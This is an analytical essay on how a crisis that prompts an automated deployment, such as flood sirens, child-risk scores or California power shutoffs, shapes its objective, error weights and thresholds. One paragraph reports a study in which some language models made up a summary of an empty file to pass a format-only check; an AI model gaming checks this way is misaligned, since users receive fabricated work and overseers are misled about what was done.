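# How a crisis that prompts an AI deployment shapes the objective the system is built to optimise

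## What an AI system's objective consists of and what a crisis can change in it

Public bodies and companies often adopt an automated system, or give an existing one a new aim, in response to a recent crisis. After a flood, they may adopt a warning system; after a terrorist attack, a watchlist; and after a child's death, software that scores families for risk. Each system has an objective, which is what its owners want it to achieve. One worry is that the crisis distorts the objective, so that the system guards against one party's risk and neglects harms to other people. Whether this worry is right depends on what an objective consists of, because a crisis can change one part of it and leave the rest unchanged.

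### Five choices in one flood warning

In a hypothetical small town, a road fords a river. One night a driver tries to cross in high water and drowns. Within three months the council buys a flood-warning model. Every hour the model uses rainfall and gauge readings to estimate the probability that the ford will soon be dangerous. When that probability is high enough, the system texts the town and lowers a barrier across the road. Forty households live on the far bank, and their drive to the hospital takes fifty minutes longer when the barrier is down.

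The goal "warn people about floods" leaves almost everything about this system undecided. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides automated decision systems into five parts: the data about each case, the outcome the model predicts, the category a case is put in based on its score, the action someone takes, and the change in procedure that comes from adopting the tool at all. The council has to make a choice about each part.

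The objective needs a target, the outcome that the model learns to predict. The council cares about drownings, but the town has only one on record, which is too few for a model to learn from. So the supplier uses a proxy, a measurable stand-in, and predicts water above one metre at the ford. Such choices get little scrutiny. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) reports on six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team whose staff kept renegotiating what to predict but seldom explicitly considered ethics when they did. In the paper's hiring example, an employer who wants "good" sales staff may settle for predicted sales figures because those are easy to monitor. With floods, the gap between the proxy and the real concern can be wide. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (SAPEA, 2025), a review for the European Commission, points out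 that a satellite image may show how far the water has spread but not how many people it has trapped.

The council also has to decide how much each kind of mistake matters. A miss is a real danger that the system fails to flag, and a false alarm is a flag where there was no danger. Error costs are the weights that an objective gives to each, and the threshold is the score or probability above which the system acts. In *Warnings based on risk matrices*, Taggart and Wilke (2025) work through the example of a fictitious river town where residents supply the weights. At three metres a causeway floods, and residents think a miss is about as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold for a warning is 50%. At four metres the primary school has to close, and a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, which lowers the threshold to 25%. At six metres a third of the town is cut off, and a miss is four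 times as bad, which lowers it to 20%. Real towns may ask fewer people. A drainage district in Galveston County, Texas, has a new AI-powered platform that texts people when water rises to an at-risk level, and officials determine that level, according to Route Fifty's *Local Texas officials turn to AI to enhance flood management* (2026).

The weights in an AI system's objective reflect somebody's preferences, whoever sets them. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Alignment of AI Systems' Risk Attitudes, and Four Real-Life Examples*, argues that any automated recommendation carries an attitude to risk and that no attitude is the correct one. In one example, a patient's needle biopsy had come back negative but her scan was still a little fuzzy, and an AI system with cautious settings recommended a surgical test. The patient, who minded the risk of infection and the pain of recovery more than the system's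 designers had allowed for, took a second opinion and declined. She had no cancer twenty-five years later, but that is weak evidence that she chose well, since a foolish gamble can also succeed. The example matters because the weights did not reflect her preferences, although she was the one who would have suffered from an unnecessary surgical test or a missed cancer.

The objective also depends on whom the system covers and with what data. Nobody can give a gauge-based warning for a stretch of river that has no gauge. *Kerr County has new flood sirens* (Satija and Grunau, 2026) reports that nine gauges measured the Guadalupe River in Kerr County, Texas, a year after floods killed more than 100 people there in July 2025. Only two of them were on the river's headwater forks, which together run for more than forty miles. People on an unmeasured stretch are left out of the objective even though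 nobody decided to exclude them. Past decisions also leave gaps in the data. Raji and colleagues give the example of a court that detains a defendant and so never learns whether that person would have come back for trial. Likewise, once the town lowers the barrier on every flagged night, it stops learning on which of those nights a driver could have crossed.

What the system does after a flag is a separate choice. A needless text takes a moment's attention, but a needless barrier may do far more harm to a patient on the far bank. So if the council buys the texts first and adds the barrier a year later, it has made false alarms more harmful without changing the threshold. The action also may not help the people whom the model ranks as most in danger. Raji and colleagues describe a score that many American localities use to ration housing for homeless people. It estimates who is most likely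 to become homeless again without extra support, not who would gain most from that support. Localities adopted it after a federal mandate to have some formal scheme for setting priorities, before it had been widely validated.

The last part of the objective is the measure of success. If the council counts drownings at the ford, it will almost certainly count none next year, with or without the model. If it counts the share of floods flagged, the supplier can score perfectly by flagging every wet night. A respected statistic can also mislead. The developers of the Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital warning tool, reported that it ranked patients by risk with a score above 0.80, where 1 is perfect. An outside evaluation cited by Raji and colleagues found that it missed 67% of patients with sepsis and flagged too many without it. Taggart and Wilke address this problem by setting the scoring rules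 in advance. Their residents weight the decisions between no warning and yellow, yellow and orange, and orange and red in the ratio 1:3:10. Forecasters see those weights before they issue any warnings, so that they know where to put their effort.

The law uses "objective" more narrowly. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) reserve the term for goals internal to the system, such as minimising a cost function, and treat the setting in which people use the system as part of its "intended purpose". Under that definition, the barrier is not part of the objective. The broader definition is more useful for studying crises, because a council in a hurry may leave the cost function alone and change only what happens after a flag.

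### What counts as a crisis-prompted deployment

A crisis-prompted deployment is a system that someone adopts, or gives a new aim, because of a particular disaster, attack, death or scare. Kerr County's flood sirens are an example. Within months of the July 2025 floods, the Texas legislature passed two laws on warning sirens, and the Texas Water Development Board's *Flash Flood Warning Siren Guide* (2026) sets out what communities must now do. The statute defines a "flash flood-prone area" as one included in the governor's disaster declaration for those floods, a definition that covers thirty counties. The disaster therefore determined which population the requirement covers, and a county with the same hazard but outside the declaration has no such duty.

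A system is crisis-prompted if someone adopted it because of a crisis, regardless of when it runs. SAPEA mostly reviews software for use during emergencies, such as tools that map damage from the air or summarise field reports, and much of it could be used in any flood. Accidents that AI causes are a separate matter, because the system comes before the harm. But if a company's product contributes to a death and the company then retunes the product, the retuning is crisis-prompted.

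In some cases, it is unclear whether a crisis prompted the deployment. Route Fifty presents the Galveston platform in the context of the July 2025 deaths, but the president of the district's board justifies it by an ongoing risk, saying that flooding is the main threat to lives and property in the county. The district might well have bought the platform anyway, so this case is weak evidence of what crises do.

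### Narrowing, and three things that resemble it

A stakeholder is any party that gains or loses from what the system does, including people who never chose it. In the imagined town, the stakeholders are drivers, the households across the river, people woken by a text at three in the morning, and the council itself. Narrowing is a change that leaves an objective giving too little or no weight to some stakeholders' harms while one party's risk dominates. What counts as "too little" is a judgement, and no formula settles it. A workable check is to ask what weight a harm would have received if the people who bear it had helped set the weights, as the residents do in Taggart and Wilke's example.

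Ordinary misspecification is a mistake about how to pursue a goal. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) describes the usual form, in which a court wants to predict criminal activity but cannot observe all of it, and so has to predict something else. If the town's gauge sits in a sheltered pool and reads low, everyone loses, including the council, which will want it moved. With narrowing, the owner may not want to repair anything. The two overlap when a decision should serve several targets but the designers train the system on only one.

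*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) defines specification gaming as an action that scores highly but that developers or users did not intend. In one of the paper's tests, a language model had to complete a set of tasks that included summarising an article, but the article's file was empty. The checking program tested only whether the answer had the right format, and some models made up a summary. A system with a narrowed objective differs because it does what its owners intended, as when a barrier comes down on every doubtful night because that is what the council paid for.

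Function creep, the later use of a system for new purposes, is also different. *The concept of function creep* (2021) defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in what a data-processing system properly does. If the police start reading number plates from the camera at the ford, that is function creep, but the flood objective may be exactly as fair or unfair as before.

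A smoke alarm is a hard case for the definition of narrowing. It has one aim, and its design gives no weight to false alarms from burnt toast, yet it wrongs hardly anybody. The person it wakes is usually the person it protects, the noise is brief, and a button stops it. Suppose instead that the alarm is in a block of flats, the landlord sets its sensitivity, and each alarm calls out the fire brigade at the tenant's expense. The landlord is answerable for a fire but pays nothing for a false alarm. The alarm still has one aim, but one person now sets the weights and another pays for the errors. Having one aim is therefore not enough for narrowing, which also depends on who bears the neglected harm, how large that harm is, and whether anything outside the system protects against it.

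### The argument in five premises

The case for expecting narrowing after a crisis runs as follows.

1. A tragedy makes one kind of error salient.
2. The deploying body is more exposed to that error than to its opposite.
3. People fix the objective while both of these hold.
4. Optimisation sacrifices what the objective leaves out.
5. The objective outlasts the crisis.

Therefore the system serves one party's risk at others' expense.

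Kerr County supports the claim about salience, with a complication. In 2016 the county considered flood sirens, and about fifty residents came to a public meeting. Tom Moser, a former commissioner, recalled in Michigan Public's *How flood sirens could have saved lives in Texas* (2025) that their main worry was false alarms in the night, and that the county took the sirens out of its plan. In the week after the 2025 floods, the state's lieutenant governor called for sirens and promised that the state would pay. The feared error had changed from a false alarm to a missed flood. But outdoor sirens do most for people camping by the river, who are often visitors, and the recorded objections in 2016 came from residents. The earlier objective may therefore have been the narrow one, and the disaster may have widened it. Records showing that officials weighed both errors much the same after a tragedy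 as before would be evidence against the premise.

The second premise concerns institutional risk, meaning danger to the deploying body itself, such as blame, liability or lost office. Wes Virdell, who represents Kerr County in the Texas House, told Satija and Grunau that sirens were not the best solution, but he sponsored the bill anyway because opposing everything "makes it look like you don't care". One politician's remark doesn't show how agencies behave. Against the premise, the Texas Water Development Board requires every community with the new sirens to have a policy for reducing false alarms, and its sample policy suspends automatic activation after three false alarms within twelve months. The premise fails if false alarms generally harm deploying bodies about as much as misses do, whether through financial losses, lawsuits or lost public trust.

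The Texas siren law took effect on 5 September 2025, two months after the floods, and it settled the action early. When a Kerr County commissioner asked in mid-2026 about lights and gates to keep drivers off flooded crossings, a colleague replied that the legislature had allocated no money for them. Moser, by then leading the county's project team, said installing the sirens first was less than optimal, "but that's what the Legislature wants". The Board's guide notes that people are most at risk in evening floods, when they are usually indoors, and so requires communities to link the sirens to public messaging. The threshold was still undecided a year after the deaths, when the county's emergency manager described the activation protocols as a "work in progress". The crisis fixed one component within weeks and had yet to fix another, so the third premise has to be checked separately for each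 component. It would be false of any component that predates the event, or that people reconsider once they are calmer.

A theorem about what happens to attributes that an objective omits supports the fourth premise, which the California power shutoffs put to the test. The premise would fail wherever an omitted harm stays the same after deployment, either because the system doesn't affect it or because something else keeps it from rising. In the imagined town, an ambulance stationed on the far bank would keep the harm from rising.

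Persistence is plausible for hardware, since a siren typically lasts 20 to 30 years according to the Board's guide. But a software threshold can be changed in an afternoon, and sunset clauses or scheduled reviews that actually alter the weights would count against the fifth premise. Neglect would also count against it. An older warning system on the Guadalupe had fallen into disrepair long before the 2025 floods, which is a different kind of failure from an objective that lasts too long.

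Even if all five premises are true, they don't establish the conclusion, because a heavy weight on misses may be right. Taggart and Wilke's residents weighted misses four to one for the worst floods, even though the story they were given included no drowning to frighten them. To conclude that a lopsided objective is unfair, one must also show that the neglected harm is large and falls mainly on people the system doesn't protect.

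### Cases that are not machine learning

Some systems relevant to this argument use rule-based screening without machine learning. Terrorist watchlists and hospital triage scores, for instance, largely apply criteria that people wrote down. The European Commission's definition of AI excludes systems that only execute rules "defined solely by natural persons", but includes expert systems that draw inferences from knowledge people have encoded. SAPEA also excludes static rule-based systems.

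Systems that follow hand-written rules still have objectives. A council's rule "Lower the barrier when the gauge reads one metre" contains a target, a threshold, a population, an action and, eventually, a measure by which the council judges it. The council has chosen by hand what a learning algorithm would partly have fitted to data, and a frightened council can choose badly with either method. Hand-written rules have an advantage as evidence because the threshold is often written down. But a fixed rule, unlike an optimising system, does not search for ways to improve its score, so it is less likely to sacrifice what the score omits. A rule-based watchlist can therefore show how fear of missing a case has a lasting effect on a threshold, but it is weaker evidence about what optimisation does to omitted harms, unless the staff who run it are under pressure to improve its scores themselves.

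## Why a tragedy makes one kind of error count for more, and for whom

The first two premises of the case for narrowing are that a tragedy makes one kind of error salient and that the deploying body is more exposed to that error than to its opposite. Each premise needs its own evidence, because either can be true without the other. A traveller who has watched a plane crash on television may be afraid of flying without having to answer to anyone for the crash, and a safety official may dread an inquiry while knowing how small the danger is.

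### How one event comes to stand for many

People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. In *Availability* (1973), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman played people lists of names. In some lists, the women were famous and the men, who were slightly more numerous, were not. Most people who heard these lists thought they had heard more women's names. The heuristic usually works because common things tend to be easy to recall. It fails when an example is memorable for another reason, and horror makes examples at least as memorable as fame does.

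Availability distorts people's estimates of how likely an outcome is. In *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that when an outcome arouses strong emotion, people focus on how bad it would be and barely consider its probability at all. In one experiment Sunstein cites, people would pay only a little more to avoid a near-certain electric shock than to avoid a 1% chance of one. The two errors need different remedies. Better flood records can correct an official who overestimates the chance of a flood, but they won't sway one who has stopped thinking about the chance and wants a threshold low enough to catch every case.

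Neither habit explains why a whole legislature would change its mind in the same month. Timur Kuran and Sunstein offered an explanation in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). People who hear others voice a fear treat it as information and repeat it, which makes the danger even easier to call to mind. Some who privately doubt it join in anyway, because doubters look callous. Wes Virdell, the Texas legislator who sponsored the siren bill while thinking sirens second best, is a nearly pure case of this reputational pressure. The law changed even though his own estimate of the risk may not have.

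*After Disaster* (1997), by the political scientist Thomas Birkland, defines a focusing event as one that is sudden, rare and harmful, strikes a particular place or group, and becomes known to the public and to policymakers at about the same time. A flood that kills campers overnight fits this definition, but ambulances that arrive a few minutes late week after week do not, even if the delays kill more people in the end. This is one reason to expect disasters to draw much more attention to some errors than to others.

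The most developed argument about how one vivid case affects the writing of a general rule comes from law, where common-law judges make rules in the course of deciding disputes. *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (Schauer, 2006) argues that having a real dispute to decide often makes it harder to see how a rule would work in practice, although lawyers have traditionally thought that it helps. A rule governs a whole class of future cases, so the judge has to guess what that class looks like, and will tend to assume that the case in the courtroom is typical simply because it is the one at hand. That case also anchors later estimates, even among people who have been warned about the effect, and the judge looks for its striking features in other cases. Having to decide the case makes all this worse, because people absorbed in a task overlook things in plain view.

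One of Schauer's examples is *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), in which the US Supreme Court had to decide which expert witnesses other courts should hear. The expert wanted to testify that a defect had made a tyre fail, although its owners had driven it until it was bald and had repaired it badly several times. Schauer thinks the Court, while looking at one of the worst experts, in effect set a threshold for all of them that suited bogus ones, without any serious data on how many experts are bogus.

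Schauer also notes that a rule that gives the right result 99% of the time is usually a good one, but if only the other 1% of cases come to court, judges will think the rule is broken and keep adjusting it. Warning thresholds have the same problem, because nobody holds a hearing about the nights when the ford stayed open and everyone got home.

Schauer mainly criticises courts, and thinks legislatures do better because they can make law without a particular case before them. But Schauer grants that laws made after a salient disaster suffer from the same distortion, and cites Megan's Law, the American statute on notifying communities about sex offenders, which is named after a murdered seven-year-old. Rachlinski, replying in the same law review, contrasts courts, which build law up from individual cases, with legislatures, which start from general rules. A deployment prompted by a crisis combines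 the two awkwardly, because officials write a rule that applies to everyone at once, as a legislature does, but may have only one case to go on.

Schauer's examples show that the distortion can happen, but not how often. Schauer admits that they may be unrepresentative, since he has the same biases as everybody else. *Judges as Rulemakers*, a second reply to Schauer and an essay on traditional common-law method, accepts his account of the risks but suggests that his verdict on the common law may be too severe. Measuring the size of the distortion requires counting people's actual decisions.

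### What doctors and travellers did after a bad outcome

Doctors are a useful example because they make the same choice repeatedly. Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that can cause blood clots, which can lead to strokes. Warfarin prevents clots but can cause severe bleeding. A doctor can therefore harm a patient by prescribing warfarin or by withholding it, and may see either harm occur.

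Choudhry, Anderson and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of adverse events on prescribing warfarin in patients with atrial fibrillation*, used health records from Ontario, Canada, to compare doctors' prescribing before and after a patient had a serious bleed while taking warfarin or a stroke while not taking it. They found 530 doctors who had a patient admitted to hospital with such a bleed and who treated other patients with atrial fibrillation in the 90 days on either side of it. For each doctor, they compared the last newly discharged patient before the bleed with the first one after it, then repeated the comparison for later periods. They did the same for doctors whose patient had a stroke, 704 of them in the first period. In the table, 1 means no change in the odds that the next patient received warfarin, and the brackets hold the 95% confidence interval.

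| Days after the event | Odds ratio after a patient's bleed | Odds ratio after a patient's stroke |
|---|---|---|
| 0–90 | 0.79 (0.62–1.00) | 0.95 (0.75–1.19) |
| 91–180 | 0.60 (0.46–0.79) | 1.05 (0.82–1.34) |
| 181–270 | 0.61 (0.46–0.81) | 1.22 (0.96–1.55) |
| 271–360 | 0.72 (0.54–0.97) | 1.23 (0.96–1.58) |

A bleed made doctors more reluctant to prescribe warfarin, and the effect lasted for most of a year. At its strongest, it cut the share of patients who received the drug by about 12 percentage points, from 48%. More than nine in ten patients in the main comparison were at high risk of stroke, so many of those who went without warfarin probably should have had it. The same doctors kept prescribing ACE inhibitors, a different class of heart drug, at much the same rate, which suggests that they had not simply become warier of all medicines or started seeing a different sort of patient.

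Choudhry and colleagues conclude that a stroke made no difference to later prescribing, but their table is less decisive. In the second half of the year, the odds of prescribing were 22% or 23% higher, with confidence intervals that only just include no change. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a 30% rise, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. It is safer to conclude that a bleed changed prescribing sooner and more than a stroke did.

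Choudhry and colleagues suggest two causes. The first is availability, because a bleed that puts a patient in hospital is dramatic and easy to remember. But a stroke is dramatic too, so availability can't be the whole explanation. The second is that doctors may regret harm they caused by acting more than harm they failed to prevent. Withholding warfarin from someone who then has a stroke is the medical counterpart of a miss, and the doctors became more willing to risk that. A tragedy can therefore also push an objective towards doing too little, if somebody's action caused it.

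Childbirth shows both directions more clearly. Manasvini Singh, a health economist, published a study in *Science* in 2021 of 86,345 deliveries by 231 physicians at two hospitals. After complications in one delivery, physicians were more likely to switch to the other method for the next patient. In figures released by UMass Amherst, where Singh worked, a complicated caesarean made a vaginal delivery 0.6 to 2.4 percentage points more likely for the next patient, and a complicated vaginal delivery made a caesarean 0.1 to 1.1 points more likely. These effects are small and vary with the statistical model. *Physicians’ flawed heuristics in the delivery room* (Li and Colby, 2021) nonetheless reports that the switching held up across 2,560 versions of the analysis and slightly worsened outcomes for mothers and babies.

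The best-known figures on the harm from such avoidance concern American roads after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, argues that people who were afraid to fly drove instead, and that some of them died as a result. Air travel in October 2001 was 20% lower than a year earlier. In the last three months of 2001, miles driven on rural interstate highways, where much long-distance driving takes place, were up 5.2% on a year earlier, compared with 1% in the months before the attacks. To estimate the deaths, Gigerenzer took the average number of fatal crashes in each month from 1996 to 2000, added nine a month because 2001 was already running that far above the average, and counted the crashes above this baseline in the year after the attacks. The excess was 1,505 fatal crashes, or about 1,595 deaths, six times the number of passengers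 killed on the four planes.

Other researchers dispute both the number and the mechanism. Gigerenzer's first estimate, in *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004), was 353 deaths over only three months. Su, Tran and colleagues (2009), in *Driving under the influence (of stress)*, re-examined those months and found no significant national rise in driving or deaths. They did find more deaths in the Northeast and more fatal accidents in which police issued drink or drug citations, and they attributed both to stress rather than a switch from planes to cars. But their test of miles driven used only nine monthly figures, too few to rule out a sizeable increase. Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2009), in *Driving fatalities after 9/11*, adjusted for weather, road conditions and time trends. They estimated 327 deaths a month in late 2001, about three times Gigerenzer's rate for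 the same period, and as many as 2,300 in all.

The critique *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents: An Example of the Ecological Fallacy?* raises another problem with the data. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of drawing conclusions about individuals from group totals, and nobody recorded which of the dead would otherwise have flown. Some people may also have given up flying to avoid the new security queues rather than because they feared hijackers. An increase in road deaths seems likely, but the data don't support a single figure for how many people fear killed.

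By contrast, after bombs on commuter trains killed about 200 people in Madrid in March 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains for about two months but didn't drive more, and Gigerenzer reports that fatal highway accidents fell. Avoiding a vivid danger does hidden damage only when the alternative is dangerous. Likewise, the barrier at the ford does little harm if the other road to the hospital is quick.

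These studies are decent evidence that a bad outcome changes what individuals do next, but weaker evidence about institutions. The travellers were choosing for themselves. The doctors were choosing for others, as institutions do, but one patient at a time and without a committee. A committee might dilute one member's fear, or the fear might spread to the rest, and we can't tell which from these studies.

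### When a large change of mind is reasonable

A disaster is also evidence, and a town that has just flooded would be foolish to ignore what it has learned about floods. Schauer accepts that last week's hurricane carries some information, but thinks the experiments on availability already allow for this and measure only the distortion that remains. That seems too quick, because a story about a neighbour's unreliable car may add almost nothing to the statistics, while the first flood in a place with no records may provide most of what anyone there knows about floods.

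Bayes' rule, which specifies how far evidence should shift a belief, gives the exact size of the difference. Suppose that dangerous floods strike a town at random, at a steady but unknown yearly rate. A gamma distribution, Gamma(*a*, *b*), is a convenient way to represent a belief about that rate. It works as though the believer had already seen *a* floods in *b* years, so the expected rate is *a*/*b*. To update the belief, one adds the number of new floods to *a* and the number of new years of observation to *b*.

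An old town has long records, and its belief is Gamma(2, 20). A new town has little more than a hunch, and its belief is Gamma(0.2, 2). Both expect 0.1 floods a year, or one every ten years. Then each has one flood in one year:

- Old town: (2 + 1)/(20 + 1) = 3/21 ≈ 0.14 floods a year.
- New town: (0.2 + 1)/(2 + 1) = 1.2/3 = 0.4 floods a year.

Both towns start from the same expectation, but the same flood raises the old town's estimate by less than half and quadruples the new town's. The changes differ because the old town gives the latest year a weight of 1 in 21, and the new town gives it 1 in 3. Neither town has made a mistake, though someone who saw only the new town's estimate quadruple after a single flood might wrongly call it panic.

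The calculation also predicts that the town whose estimate rose more should see it fall more during calm years. If five quiet years follow, the old town's estimate drops to 3/26, about 0.12, and the new town's to 1.2/8, or 0.15. Alarm that stays at its peak through years of calm needs some other explanation. One possibility is that the rate has changed, since the calculation assumes it is steady. A warming climate can make old flood records misleading, and one attempted attack, such as the one on an airliner in December 2009, may reveal a method that others will copy.

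By this standard the doctors did badly. Clinical trials had measured warfarin's benefits in large numbers of patients, so one more bleed should hardly have changed a prescriber's view of the drug. The physicians' switching between delivery methods is even harder to defend. Li and Colby point out that switching would make sense if the next patient closely resembled the last, but two consecutive patients of the same physician usually don't. In Singh's data only the most recent delivery had an effect, and the effect was gone once the two deliveries were more than 72 hours apart, even though a delivery is just as informative after three days. More experienced physicians also switched more often, when their longer records should have made them less sensitive to a single case.

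Many bodies that adopt a system after a disaster are more like the new town, or are in both positions at once. Floods on the Guadalupe had killed people before 2025, notably in 1987, so Kerr County had reason to know that such floods happen. It had much less reason to know how many people one could kill in a single night. A large change in the county's view of how many people a flood could kill would be easier to justify than an equally large change in its view of whether such floods would come.

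None of this gives a council a reason to change its error costs, and the objection from evidence proves less than it seems to. A flood is evidence of how often floods happen, so it should change the model's probabilities. The system will then act more often even if the error costs stay the same. Take Taggart and Wilke's residents, who thought a miss was three times as bad as a false alarm and so wanted a warning at 25%. Suppose the old model would have put the danger at 10% on a particular evening. If floods turn out to be 1.4 times as common as the town believed, the figure rises to about 14% and the barrier stays up. If they are four times as common, it rises to about 31% and the barrier comes down. If a council updates its model and then also lowers the threshold purely because floods now seem more likely, it counts the same evidence twice.

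The council may have good reasons to lower the threshold. The event may have shown that a miss is worse than people had thought, for example because a driver has only seconds to get out of a car in fast water. Or the supplier may need a year to retrain the model, and a lower threshold is a crude but sensible stopgap until then. Outsiders will find it hard to tell either reason from fright. It would help if the council recorded which reason it was relying on, since the stopgap ought to end when the new model arrives.

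### Who answers for a miss

A council that had updated its beliefs correctly could still give one kind of error more weight, because it might be protecting itself. Rothstein, Huber and Gaskell (2006), in *A theory of risk colonisation*, distinguish this institutional risk from societal risk, the danger to the public. Once a council takes charge of flood warnings, any drowning at the ford is potentially a failure by the council, so it has to manage the risk to itself as well as the risk to the public. Colonisation occurs when the institutional risk begins to govern how the council handles the societal risk.

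R. Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians usually care more about escaping blame than earning credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains of the same size. Christopher Hood's *The Blame Game* (2011) catalogues how officials avoid blame, including by following a fixed protocol so that nobody can fault an individual's judgement. A risk score suits that purpose well, because an official who acts on a high score can point to it afterwards. Overriding a high score leaves a record that a later inquiry can examine.

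Official inquiries mostly examine failures to protect a child, rather than wrongful removals. Pennsylvania requires child welfare agencies to investigate and report on every death or near death in which they suspect abuse. Garcia, Ibekwe-Okafor and Wasch (2022), in *‘Almost everything else goes to the wayside’*, interviewed 19 caseworkers, managers and regional leaders in the state who had handled such cases. They recommend that agencies cut the caseloads of staff assigned to these cases and help them prepare for the review. In 2018 the state had 45 deaths from maltreatment, few enough for an agency to examine individually, and more than 16,000 children in care outside their homes. Judges review removals, so a family that wrongly loses a child has some recourse, but a hearing about one family is very different from a public report on what the agency got wrong.

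Some made-up numbers for the ford show why false alarms seldom get a report of their own. Suppose the council lowers the barrier needlessly on 30 nights a year, and on three of those nights somebody on the far bank has to go to hospital and the journey takes fifty minutes longer than it should. On the other 27 nights, the closure only annoys drivers. If the delay kills one patient in fifty, needless closures cause 0.06 deaths a year, or about one every 17 years. The old town expected 0.1 floods a year, so even if every flood would have drowned a driver and the barrier saved them all, it would prevent 0.1 deaths a year, which is of the same order. But the paper would report a drowning with the date and the driver's name and photograph, while the patient's death certificate would record a heart attack, and the family might never learn that the road could have been open.

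Something similar happened in Alberta, Canada, in February 2026, after a school shooting at Tumbler Ridge in neighbouring British Columbia left nine people dead. According to paNOW's *Alberta RCMP receive more reports of people with weapons* (2026), police received four reports of a person with a weapon within a week, more than usual, and several schools locked their doors for hours. One report was unfounded. The police spokesman thought the caller was simply mistaken, and encouraged people to go on calling "guilt-free". That advice is defensible, because the other reports had substance. One led to charges against a man who had fired a cap gun in front of a principal, and another concerned a student who investigators believe had earlier brought a gun to school. Still, a mistaken report has no consequences for the caller, while the police spend an afternoon on it and pupils are kept behind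 locked doors.

It is harder to establish how common self-protection is among officials, since few people disclose it. *C. Y. A.* (Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer, 2018) surveyed 950 managers in a public administration about defensive decisions, in which a manager believes one option is best for the organisation but picks another because it is personally safer. On average, the managers said that 2.5 of their ten most important decisions in the past year were defensive. They may have under-reported such decisions out of embarrassment, or over-reported them to complain about their employer. The survey also covers ordinary management, so it can't show that a tragedy makes defensive decisions more frequent.

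Self-protection also varies with the organisation. In an experiment reported in *Coping with uncertainty* (Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues, 2025), 315 managers responded to scenarios. They made more defensive decisions when staff felt unsafe speaking up and the leader also seemed inauthentic, but either a safe climate or an authentic leader was enough to offset the lack of the other. So two agencies facing the same danger and the same law may protect themselves to quite different degrees.

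Self-protection can also lead officials to flag fewer people. Battini and Decarolis, in *Defensive Administration*, describe officials who hold back from useful decisions, or do nothing, because they fear personal losses if they act. Hood's catalogue also includes avoiding blame by not providing a service at all. Whether officials do more or less depends on which error they are penalised for. A child protection agency has reason to remove more children if it must answer for every child who dies at home, and fewer if its staff face lawsuits over wrongful removals. California's electric utilities can be liable for fires that their lines start, so they have reason to switch the lines off.

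### When false alarms are costly to the institution

False alarms sometimes have consequences for the organisation that raised them. In January 2020 police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams for shoplifting after facial recognition software wrongly matched a photograph of him to security footage. Williams sued, and under a 2024 settlement the city's police may no longer arrest anyone based on a match alone. The settlement left the software's threshold unchanged, but limiting what officers can do after a match is often the quicker way to make false alarms less harmful.

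The largest institutional penalty so far fell on the Dutch government, whose cabinet resigned in January 2021 over the treatment of parents wrongly accused of childcare benefit fraud. For years the tax authority, with a risk-scoring model among its tools, had made these accusations and ordered many parents to repay sums they could not afford. Tough enforcement had followed a 2013 scandal over gangs that used Bulgarian migrants to claim benefits, so here too one vivid kind of missed fraud had shaped policy. But the parents had waited years for the resignation, and the prime minister's party again won the most seats at the election two months later.

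In both cases, the false alarms began to count against the systems only after someone publicly tied them to identifiable victims, as misses are from the start. Williams was a named person with a lawyer. The Dutch parents had journalists, members of parliament and eventually an inquiry to connect thousands of separate letters into one scandal. Where false alarms are minor, or the people who suffer them don't know that the system was wrong, no one is likely to make that connection publicly. This applies to a patient on the far bank of the ford and to anyone whom a secret score has delayed or turned down.

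Kerr County's officials found in 2016 that sirens are different, because a false alarm at night wakes everyone at once and they all know whom to blame.

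## Harms the objective leaves out: power shutoffs after California's wildfires

A needless power cut is as noticeable as a needless siren and lasts far longer. In late 2019, California's three largest private electric utilities cut off customer accounts more than two million times to stop their lines from starting wildfires. Yet the state's regulator later found that they had barely considered how losing power would affect people. The episode is a good test of the fourth premise, that optimisation sacrifices what the objective leaves out.

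### Why omitted attributes fall

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a mathematical version of the premise, with a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot that can change them. The person always prefers more of each attribute, but the attributes draw on shared resources, so past a certain point one can rise only if another falls. The person gives the robot a proxy objective that covers only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps raising its score for as long as the resources allow.

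Two attributes are enough to show the effect. Suppose a region's residents care about safety from power-line fires, *f*, and a reliable electricity supply, *r*. Their welfare is *f* + *r*, neither number can fall below zero, and the resource limit is *f*² + *r*² ≤ 100. (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a limit of the same form in an example about recommending online content.) The robot's objective contains only *f*, and the robot starts from a state with plenty of power and little protection from fire.

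| Fire safety, *f* | Reliable supply, *r* | Welfare, *f* + *r* |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 9.6 | 12.4 |
| 6 | 8 | 14 |
| 8 | 6 | 14 |
| 9.6 | 2.8 | 12.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

The early steps help, because a region that has neglected fire safety gains more in safety than it loses in supply. Welfare peaks when safety and supply are equal, at about 7.1 each. After that, the region loses more in supply than it gains in safety, but the robot keeps trading one for the other and leaves the region worse off than it was at the start.

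Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the robot could score higher by lowering it a little and using the freed resources on a listed attribute, so it would not have settled. This need not be disastrous. If something stopped supply from falling below 6, the region in the table would finish at 14, better than it began.

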